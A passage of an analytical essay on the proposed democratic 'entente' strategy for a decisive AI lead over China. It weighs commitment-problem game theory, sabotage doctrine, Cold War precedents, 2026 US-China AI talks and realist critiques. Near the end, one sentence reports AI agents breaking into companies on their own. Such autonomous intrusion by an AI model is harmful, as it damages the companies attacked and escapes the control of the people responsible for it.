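| Amodei, September 2026 | Slow its AI development, as far as others can verify it | Democracies would be slowing down too |

The coalition's terms are far from a draft treaty. "Giving up competing" could mean closing China's frontier labs, cutting its navy or ending AI exports, and Beijing would lose very different things in each case. An agreement would have to limit something countable, such as chips or the size of training runs. It would also have to settle who could inspect Chinese data centres and whether Chinese inspectors could enter American ones. The New START treaty of 2010, for example, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and up to 18 inspections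 a year. Limits on AI would be harder to check than limits on missiles, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or a cyberattack.

Supporters also haven't offered the Communist Party a guarantee that it would stay in power, which it would probably want more than medicine. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow him, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. Democracies would find it unpleasant to guarantee a dictatorship's survival, but the United States came close when John F. Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by promising not to invade Cuba.

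### A bargain with a government the coalition hopes to weaken

The plan's later stages make such a guarantee difficult. In their essays, Amodei and Corr both hope that AI will go on to defeat censorship and help people in autocracies win democratic reforms.

Chinese officials can read these essays too, and they might try to accept AI's medical benefits while blocking uncensored access to it. A hospital can use AI to design drugs without letting the public ask it about Tiananmen Square. The bargain might then hold, but AI would make the regime richer and perhaps more secure. If the coalition insisted on uncensored access, Beijing would have to accept a threat to its power to get the benefits. Corr hopes it would do so voluntarily, but that assumes China's leaders care more about their citizens' health and wealth than about their own power.

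Governments sometimes sign agreements that later weaken them. In 1975 Leonid Brezhnev wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, so he signed the Helsinki Final Act, which also contained promises on human rights. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reportedly reassured colleagues that they would remain masters in their own house. The next year, Soviet dissidents set up a group to monitor whether the government kept the promises, and similar groups spread through the Soviet bloc.

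China's leaders have had decades to study how the Cold War ended for the Soviet Union. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow took over a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Why a weakening state may resist early

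Even a bargain without hidden dangers could fail because of a commitment problem, one of the explanations for war that the political scientist James Fearon gave in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War is destructive, so there is usually some peaceful division of whatever two states dispute that would leave both better off than fighting. They may still fail to agree on it if one side can't credibly promise to keep the bargain once it has grown stronger. The weakening side may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

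Suppose China and the coalition dispute something worth 100 points, such as influence in Asia. The next year accounts for 10 of those points and all later years for 90. If China resists now, it has a 50 per cent chance of getting all 100 points, but it loses 15 points from the conflict either way, so it can expect 50 − 15 = 35.

If China waits a year, the coalition's AI lead reduces China's chance of resisting successfully to 10 per cent. Resisting then would gain China an expected 9 points but still lose it 15, so China would have to accept whatever the coalition offered, including nothing. Even if the coalition let China have all 10 points in the first year, waiting would be worth only 10, and China would do better to resist now.

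Both sides would prefer a deal. If the coalition would also lose 15 points in a conflict, each side can expect 35 points from fighting and 50 from an equal split. But China knows that in a year the coalition could take back China's half, and that China would by then be too weak to stop it.

If China's chance of success is *p* now and *q* later, and conflict reduces its payoff by *c*, then resisting now is worth 100*p* − *c*. Waiting is worth 10 plus the larger of 90*q* − *c* and zero.

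| Invented assumptions | Resisting now | Waiting | Better for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 35 | 10 | Resist |
| The lead doesn't change China's chances (*q* = 50%) | 35 | 40 | Wait |
| Resistance would probably fail even now (*p* = 20%) | 5 | 10 | Wait |
| Conflict costs China 60 points | −10 | 10 | Wait |
| China can rely on keeping 30 of the later 90 points | 35 | 40 | Wait |

The example assumes that each government acts as a single person who knows the odds, and that both sides agree on them. In the example, the rival can resist only once, and it gets either everything or nothing. The example also uses "resistance" for actions as different as racing harder, sabotage and war, and it leaves out the danger that both sides lose control of AI.

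The entente strategy is closest to the starting case when its supporters are most optimistic. They want a large and rapid shift in power, announce it in advance, and leave the terms until afterwards. Even if Beijing doesn't think the coalition is malicious, it has reason to worry if it expects the coalition to ask for more once it can get more.

Nuclear weapons reduce the problem. They would keep *q* high in any dispute over the Party's survival, so Beijing could safely wait, but they would also let it refuse the terms when the coalition offered them.

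Fearon's other main explanation is that states misjudge each other's strength and have reasons to bluff about their own. Trump says America is leading China "by a lot". In a reply to Amodei that appears in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer expects export controls to change the pace of competition, but writes that "China won't be locked out". A government that thinks it will catch up, even mistakenly, has little reason to accept a loser's terms.

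### Sabotage before the lead is complete

A rival that decides to resist could attack the project that threatens it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that any state making a bid for AI dominance will face sabotage. Schmidt had earlier co-written the call for "democratic advantage", and Wang had bought the "AI War" advertisement weeks before the paper appeared, so it would be hard to call either an opponent of American leadership.

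Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival would have reason to stop a bid for a decisive lead in AI, because the winner could dominate everyone else or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. The rival could begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs. If that failed, it could attack power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Because data centres are large, fragile and easier to damage than to defend, Hendrycks and colleagues think each major power can already stop the others. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they want governments to stabilise it by making clear what would provoke an attack.

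Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue more generally in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the belief that justifies racing to superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. Governments race because they believe superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but a rival with the same belief has a reason to attack before the race ends. Katzke and Futerman think each side would prefer a mutual slowdown to a race if it could trust the other to slow down too.

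A supporter could answer that an advantage might be big enough to win concessions on trade or AI safety without being so big that it provokes a war. That is plausible, but the coalition would then have to show Beijing the limits of its ambitions, and the phrase "eternal 1991" suggests that those ambitions go beyond trade.

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND argue in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025) that a state would attack only if its leader expected advanced AI to shift power greatly and thought that force could prevent this with tolerable consequences. The title of an article by Burdette and other RAND colleagues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* gives their overall view: *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* (2025).

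A leader cannot easily be sure of these things. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, tells Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi Jinping sees AI as a tool for improving many industries. Sheehan himself doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and says nuclear specialists struggle with the idea too. If Chinese leaders share his doubts, they have less reason either to attack or to surrender.

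Progress is also easy to hide. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether it is training a breakthrough model or answering customers' questions. A new algorithm leaves no visible trace, and developers can keep copies of a finished model elsewhere, so an attack on a data centre might come too late or miss the copies.

The United States faced a similar choice over China's first atomic bomb. Kennedy took a strong interest in stopping it, and his officials studied air strikes and sabotage and sounded out Moscow about joint action. Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested the bomb the next month. A strike would have risked war and only delayed the program, and American intelligence didn't fully know the sites. Deniable sabotage is less risky, but it too may only delay a program. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked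 about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them.

China can also resist without damaging data centres. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. After Trump and Xi met in late October, both governments suspended their measures for a year, so China had won a concession by resisting early.

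### The atomic monopoly

The United States offered its main rival terms while it held a technological monopoly once before, in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to large reactors, and inspect the rest. It would share the peaceful benefits and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the system was working.

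The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the steps, so that countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then work out the controls. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic commission supported the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it never took effect.

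Probably no plan would have satisfied Joseph Stalin, who had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945 and was getting help from spies. But that supports the commitment problem as an explanation, because the American monopoly was what made him hurry to end it.

In June 1948, while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs, and the whole American stockpile was only about 50. Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes, so the bomb may have discouraged escalation. The Western powers regained their previous access only after an airlift of almost eleven months.

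Supporters of the entente strategy can argue that America never really tried to use its atomic monopoly, since it never explicitly threatened to use the bomb if Moscow rejected the plan. But few American voters would have supported an atomic attack over inspections, and voters in a democratic coalition would probably feel the same.

### What brought down the Soviet Union

Amodei chose the Soviet collapse as his precedent. The West's technological lead contributed to it. Soviet computers were years behind Western ones, partly because Western governments had restricted high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc since 1949. In 1984 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned publicly that advanced conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that economic decline and isolation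 from the new global production networks pushed Moscow to retreat from the Cold War.

Other causes of the Soviet collapse were at least as important. Central planning wasted resources, and the price of oil, a main source of foreign currency, fell by more than half in 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship and allowed competitive elections, then refused to use force to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. National movements grew in the Soviet republics. In December 1991 Ukrainians voted to leave, and the Soviet Union dissolved within weeks.

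The West had been ahead in computing for decades before communist governments fell, so the gap can't explain the timing or which governments fell. In 1991 China was poorer than the Soviet Union and further behind in most technologies, yet its rulers had crushed the protests of 1989 and stayed in power. Their willingness to shoot protesters mattered more to their survival than their level of technology.

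Moscow also did not accept terms from a superior opponent. In July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union ended, it signed the START treaty, which set the same limits on strategic weapons for both sides. President George H. W. Bush had not asked for the Soviet break-up, and in August he warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". A coalition hoping to repeat 1991 would therefore need a Chinese leader like Gorbachev as well as a technological lead, and the Chinese Communist Party has spent three decades trying to keep such a leader from emerging.

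### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The US and China made some modest agreements on AI in 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on it (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their Washington summit in September, they formally set up the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House didn't define an incident. Both governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

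Washington got a hotline with China with a lead of only some months and without a coalition ultimatum. But a hotline takes no power away from either side, so China's willingness to use one tells us little about whether it would give up competing.

Trump was reluctant to go further because he thought America was ahead. As the summit ended, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A few days later he was still turning down joint work, according to the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Stan reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This is awkward for the entente strategy, which depends on the coalition wanting to share the benefits and negotiate once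 it is ahead.

Trump's position then shifted somewhat. When he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

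Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had published an unusually stark essay on governing AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). The author warns that AI could develop unexpected goals and threaten human survival. If Chinese leaders believe this, the two countries share an interest that doesn't depend on who is ahead. But jacquesthibs points out that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

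The *Qiushi* article also blames repeated export controls and exclusive "clubs" of countries for falling trust between the major powers, and for the difficulty of cooperating on military AI and joint risk assessment. Export controls and a club are the two main tools of the entente strategy. The complaint suggests that the coalition would begin negotiations with less trust because of how it gained its lead. It doesn't prove that Beijing would cooperate if the controls were lifted, since China has an interest in making the complaint.

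Other Chinese commentators see little difference between American policies. Experts interviewed for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, think Americans who want to slow AI and those who don't both want to contain China. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) describes pressure that has grown through Trump's first term, Biden's term and Trump's second. People who see American policy this way won't expect a concession to end the pressure. Irene Zhang wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September that Chinese researchers fear a permanent American lead, and in Fearon's model the prospect of lasting weakness makes a state resist early.

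### Would China accept second place?

Anthropic thinks talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large lead. It argues that if the two countries are level, companies will rush out new models and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A government that is far ahead can discuss safety without that fear, and its rival has more reason to listen.

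In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) say China won't agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Like Anthropic, they want leverage, and they would have the United States threaten to throttle China's progress. But they would use the threat to get a deal that binds both countries, whereas Anthropic wants the lead to last beyond the talks.

Anthropic has one good historical example in the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. Japan had wanted a better ratio, but it couldn't win a building race against a much richer country. An information lead also helped, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew how far it would retreat. Even with these advantages, the Americans had to scrap ships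 of their own, and they and the British had to agree not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

The nuclear agreements of the Cold War fit Salib and Goldstein's view better. Moscow rejected Baruch's plan when it had no bomb and signed the first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. In 1983 NATO began deploying American medium-range missiles in Europe, partly to pressure Moscow. Four years later, Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate such missiles on both sides. The American missiles were useful in the talks because the United States was willing to give them up.

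The nearest equivalent in AI would be the chip controls. Washington could offer to relax them in stages if China accepted inspections and limits that also applied to American companies. China would then have something to lose by cheating, because the coalition could tighten the controls again. But relaxing them would help China close the gap, and Beijing might leave the agreement once it had enough chips, so the coalition would face a commitment problem of its own. Amodei wants tighter controls even while American companies slow down, and he hasn't said what China could do to get them lifted.

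## Objections from realists and advocates of a restrained foreign policy

Salib and Goldstein would trade part of the American lead for an agreement with China. Many foreign-policy scholars go further and doubt that the United States should want such a large lead. Most of their arguments come from realism, a school of international politics much older than AI.

Realists start from the fact that there is no government above states to protect them. A state also can't be sure what its neighbours intend, so it has to look after its own safety. Realists disagree about how much power that takes. Defensive realists such as Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis think a state usually needs only enough to be secure, because seeking more frightens other states into joining forces against it. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, thinks a state can never know how much is enough. In *The Tragedy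 of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that great powers therefore look for chances to gain power over one another, and are safest when they dominate their own region and no rival dominates another.

American scholars have a related debate about grand strategy, a state's overall idea of how to keep itself secure. Some favour primacy, which means keeping the United States clearly stronger than any rival, while others favour restraint, which means fewer commitments and a narrow definition of vital interests. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, argued for restraint in his book *Restraint* (2014). He thinks the United States is already very safe because it has oceans on two sides, weak neighbours and a large nuclear arsenal. He also argues that its promises of protection let rich allies spend too little on their own defence and encourage others to take risks they would otherwise avoid.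 He would bring most troops home but keep the naval and air power to return if necessary.

Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth had defended the opposite view in "Don't Come Home, America" (*International Security*, 2012–13). They argued that American guarantees keep regional rivals from arming against each other, discourage allies from building nuclear weapons and give Washington influence over trade. In the two decades after the Soviet collapse, no coalition had formed against the United States, and its allies had rarely drawn it into a war.

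The entente strategy is a form of primacy, but a more ambitious one than Brooks and his colleagues defended. They wanted the United States to keep a position it already held, whereas Amodei's coalition would seek a new advantage large enough to set terms for everyone else.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to become safer make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Jervis showed in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

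| | Others can tell the difference | Others can't tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Defence is easier | Very stable | A dilemma, but a mild one |
| Attack is easier | No dilemma, though aggressors have an opening | The most dangerous case |

AI seems to belong in the bottom right, because the same models serve attack and defence and many people believe that AI will favour whoever moves first. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments might go to war, each expecting to win.

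Jervis illustrated the problem with the stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too. Suppose each country values a mutual slowdown at 10, racing while the other holds back at 8, a race between the two at 5, and holding back alone at 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

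If both countries become convinced that second place would be a disaster, worth −20 instead of 0, each would have to be about 93 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If they also come to value sole leadership at more than 10, racing is better for each whatever the other does. These numbers are invented, but they show how publicly claiming that a lead in AI will be decisive can make a mutual slowdown harder to reach, even if the claim is false.

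### Balancing by rivals and partners

Realists expect states to balance against a bid for superiority by building up their own strength or joining forces. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, criticizes Amodei for never discussing the security dilemma, which it says his proposals would worsen. Bauschard similarly argues that while Amodei sees a large American lead as a margin of safety, Beijing could see it as a sign that its time to act is running out.

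The strategy's name is awkward here, since the states in the original entente drew together partly in response to German overreach. Germany began building a battle fleet in 1898 to gain influence over Britain, which responded by building more ships and settling its quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue against limiting AI by treaty and reject the idea that American policy determines how China behaves. Washington can pursue policies that deter Beijing, they write, but whether those policies work depends on China's leaders. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in the 1970s that arms races are about politics. If China wants to change the balance of power in Asia anyway, American caution won't remove its reasons for building up.

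Both accounts can be partly right. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry before the American controls, so it was not merely reacting to them. But a rival with its own ambitions can still speed up when it feels threatened.

America's partners are less likely than its rivals to balance against it. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats rather than power alone, and that a strong neighbour usually worries them more than a distant one. This helps explain why Japan, India and the Philippines have moved closer to Washington as China has grown. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, which suggests that there is no general revolt against American AI.

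Partners have hedged rather than switched sides, as Britain's plans for a sovereign AI model show. If enough of them also adopt Chinese open-weight models as insurance, the coalition will still lose customers and leverage. Wohlforth has argued that a leader can be so far ahead that other states give up on balancing against it, but the United States is only months ahead in AI models.

### Is China racing for powerful AI?

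Threat inflation means making a danger look greater than the evidence warrants. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. The next year, American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the United States. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, see similar alarm in the American reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, when Senator Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling its new model a "Sputnik moment" for AI.

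Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge makes this charge most fully in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his argument that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and in his view the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

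In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke cite evidence from Chinese policy. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was near or that current methods would be enough to reach it. A 2024 resolution that Xi Jinping helped draft focused on economic reform and China's technological weak points, and also proposed an oversight system for AI safety. The government has also supported open models, which would be unlikely if it were secretly racing to build a decisive weapon.

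Spending figures support the same view. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or some $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. But a company that can't buy the best chips has less to spend money on, so low spending may reflect the export controls as much as a lack of ambition.

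At first sight, some evidence from 2026 counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh. That year's American threat assessment describes a Chinese national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), in *China's AI Arsenal*, describe a rapid Chinese push to bring AI into the armed forces. Researchers at RAND (2026) found that the Chinese military treats adopting AI as central to its plan to match or surpass the American military by mid-century.

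This shows serious competition, but not a race to powerful AI. A country can become the most influential supplier of AI by selling good, cheap models, and mid-century is a distant deadline for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction to both shortages and Beijing's priorities.

Some Chinese companies do have larger goals. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was working towards artificial superintelligence. The November essay in *Qiushi* also suggests that people close to the leadership no longer treat the idea as fantasy. But no Chinese plan made public by the end of 2026 makes reaching AGI first a national goal, though a secret state programme is possible. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it hasn't released,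 so the real gap could be larger or smaller than it looks.

Commercial interest only partly explains the American alarm. Paul Triolo, a critic of the chip controls, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that people worried about AI alignment first popularised the idea of compute as a chokepoint. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote an influential 2018 report.

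If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the United States has more room for caution than Amodei thinks. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, dismisses the idea that China will win if America slows down. But a country can threaten others without racing. China's models trail by months, and a fast follower could gain many of the same military abilities soon after the leader. Supporters of the entente strategy can also treat the same evidence as a reason to seek a lead, since a lead is easier to keep over a rival that isn't racing at full speed. Rendall and his co-authors fear that Beijing may decide to race if Washington keeps insisting that a race is under way.

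### Democracies on one side, autocracies on the other

Current Affairs calls Amodei's picture of a struggle between democracies and autocracies "Manichean", meaning it divides the world into good and evil. Realists have long objected to this view of politics. They think a state's position and interests explain its conduct better than its constitution does, and they point out that democracies have often benefited from deals with dictators. In 1972 Richard Nixon went to Beijing to meet Mao Zedong, whose rule was far harsher than Xi's, because both men feared the Soviet Union.

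Choosing coalition members by regime type would exclude Vietnam, a one-party communist state that realists might court because it has its own disputes with China and hosts a large Intel chip-assembly plant. It also assumes that democracies share interests, which they may not, as when Trump tried to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, is mostly concerned about lost agreements. He argues that Amodei inflames relations with China, the country whose help the United States most needs on AI safety. When CBS News asked about possible treaties, Amodei said the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, adding that "even the Chinese don't want that". Shultz objects to the "even", and to the suggestion that Chinese developers don't care about alignment. The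 political scientist Jeffrey Ding goes further in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, comparing Anthropic's views on China to unquestioned religious belief.

Amodei has a good answer about regimes, because his main fear is permanent dictatorship, and a theory that ignores how states govern themselves is little help in understanding that danger. A powerful AI would pose different dangers under a government that voters can remove than under one they can't. Democracies also argue in public and leak, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice when they break a promise.

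The claim that such language prevents deals is also too strong. Washington kept its chip controls and Amodei published his essays, yet Trump and Xi still set up an AI dialogue in September 2026. The language is more of an obstacle to lasting agreements, because a government that hears others call its existence the problem will doubt that any concession could satisfy them. Amodei could drop the hope of transforming China and keep nearly all the rest of his strategy. Trump has already mostly dropped that hope in his export policy, but this has not persuaded Beijing that American aims are limited.

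### Taiwan and the price of primacy

Posen thought the United States could manage with military spending of about 2.5 per cent of GDP. It spent $997 billion in 2024, or 3.4 per cent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so spending at his level would have saved roughly $260 billion that year. Brooks and his colleagues doubted that pulling back would save as much as its advocates promised.

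AI primacy is unusual in that companies pay for most of it. The four American tech giants plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, using money from their shareholders and lenders. Taxpayers would bear more of the cost if the United States took on new wars or security guarantees because of its lead.

It isn't obvious what they would get in return. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like or bring them. Chivvis and Kahl (2025) start from the same question in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment's programme on a more disciplined foreign policy.

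Advocates of restraint worry most about the US commitment to Taiwan. Posen considered it the most dangerous commitment the United States has, and among the least necessary. The entente strategy makes it much harder to give up, because the coalition's compute depends on TSMC's factories. The chip controls may also weaken one of Beijing's reasons for caution, since the less Chinese companies can buy from TSMC, the less they would lose in a war that wrecked its factories.

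In 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the global cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion. If the pursuit of AI primacy raised the annual chance of such a war by one percentage point, it would add $100 billion a year in expected costs, not counting deaths or the risk of nuclear escalation. Nobody knows how much the risk would change, and it could fall if a stronger coalition deterred an invasion.

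Some historical evidence favors the strategy's supporters. In "The Myth of Entangling Alliances" (2015), the political scientist Michael Beckley examined American military disputes since 1948 and found only five in which allies had arguably drawn the United States in. But two of the five were crises over Taiwan, in 1954 and 1995–96.

The United States would care about Taiwan's chips even if it had no interest in AI primacy, because its cars, phones and weapons need them. The strategy is therefore responsible for only part of the danger, and new TSMC factories in Arizona should slowly reduce it. The data centres in the Gulf are more clearly a new commitment. Once important American models run on a campus within range of Iranian drones, the United States has one more reason to stay in a region that advocates of restraint have long wanted it to leave.

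### What the critics would do instead

In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen work out what restraint would mean for AI. They think a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is large enough to endanger American territory, and they don't regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat. They expect power in AI to be spread among several centres, as it is with nuclear weapons.

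They want Washington to invest in data, computing power, energy and supply chains at home. It would rely less on punitive trade measures abroad and more on loose partnerships with countries that supply chips and minerals. It would welcome Europe taking charge of its own defence, and it could replace some troops with drones and shrink the military.

This restraint applies to foreign policy but not to AI. The CSIS paper still calls for the United States to be the global leader in AI, and it favours lighter regulation so that companies can grow faster. That would do little to reassure anyone worried about losing control of AI. The plan also raises the security dilemma again, because Beijing can't easily tell whether a data centre was built for prosperity or for dominance.

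Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, published by the Stimson Center, would rather the United States compete on how widely it uses AI, as Ding's work on diffusion suggests. They think public trust is the main obstacle. In a 2025 survey by the public-relations firm Edelman, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Censorship may make Chinese respondents cautious, but the American figure is low enough to support the argument by itself. Klaassen and McDonald recommend outside testing, protection for workers and more transparent governance of AI. They too want the West to win, so their proposal would make the contest safer without ending it.

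Rendall and his co-authors, whose main concern is safety, want the United States to share what it learns about alignment even if China offers nothing in return, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare this to the Cold War, when Washington gave Moscow information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because better alignment would make a dictator's AI more obedient and so help him control his citizens, which a lock on a warhead doesn't do. Sharing only the methods that prevent disasters in tests and training would carry less of this risk.

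### A realist case for taking the lead

Mearsheimer has long opposed American efforts to spread democracy, most fully in *The Great Delusion* (2018), but he also opposes a strong China. In "The Inevitable Rivalry" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2021), he blamed Washington for helping China grow rich instead of trying to slow its rise. He and Walt had earlier proposed that the United States pull back from Europe and the Gulf while helping China's neighbours contain it.

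He has also argued that a state can't normally dominate the whole world, because oceans make it too hard to project power and other great powers have nuclear weapons. The one exception he allowed, which he thought unlikely, was a state with clear nuclear superiority over its rivals. An AI that could disarm China would create that exception, so an offensive realist who thought such an AI was possible would want the United States to build it first.

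Such a realist could accept the chip controls and the military lead but reject much else in Amodei's plan. Because power is relative, the realist would argue, any benefit the coalition gives away might strengthen a future rival, so Washington should share only what it needs to keep useful allies. It would hardly matter whether those allies hold elections. An offensive realist would also expect Beijing to resist for as long as it could, and would not count on offers of medicine and growth to win it over. Lonergan and Jensen see a new interest in offensive realism in Washington, and parts of Trump's AI policy fit that description, including the talk of dominance and the lack of concern for how customers govern.

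### If powerful AI were decisive

The objections look different if one accepts supporters' biggest claim, that a large enough lead in powerful AI would let its holder impose terms on everyone else.

| Objection | If a lead brings only an ordinary advantage | If a lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Others will balance | They have time to hedge or catch up | They have more reason to resist early, but can't resist once the lead is complete |
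| The Chinese threat is inflated | Washington can wait for better evidence | Even a small chance of a Chinese lead is serious, whatever Beijing plans today |
| Dividing states by regime misreads interests | It costs the coalition useful partners and deals | The holder's regime matters more, and so do limits on a democratic holder |
| Primacy costs too much | The costs may exceed the returns | Money hardly matters, but the danger of war grows |

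If AI could give one side a decisive and lasting lead, the objection that the threat from China is inflated is weakened most. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence concerns what China is doing now, and a government that saw a decisive weapon within reach could change its plans in a month. The financial part of the cost objection also fails, since lasting security would be worth almost any price. The objections about rivals balancing against the coalition and the danger over Taiwan still apply and become more urgent, but only until one side has won.

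An AI that could defeat a nuclear deterrent would undermine the case for restraint. Posen's confidence rests on oceans and nuclear weapons, and such an AI would take away the more important of the two. The gap between a country that had it and one that didn't would be large enough to matter by Lonergan and Jensen's own standard. But this wouldn't mean that the United States should race. Its vital interest would be to keep rivals from getting such an AI, and an agreement that nobody would build one could also serve that interest, if both sides could verify it.

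Some critics don't believe in the technology. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero and thinks that companies and defence contractors profit from both the hopes and the fears about it. He argues that computers can't supply the judgement and commitment that war requires. A year later, his forecast looks much too confident, now that AI agents have broken into companies on their own and models have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. His warning that leaders may start long wars because they expect too much of AI still deserves attention, since it doesn't depend on the forecast.

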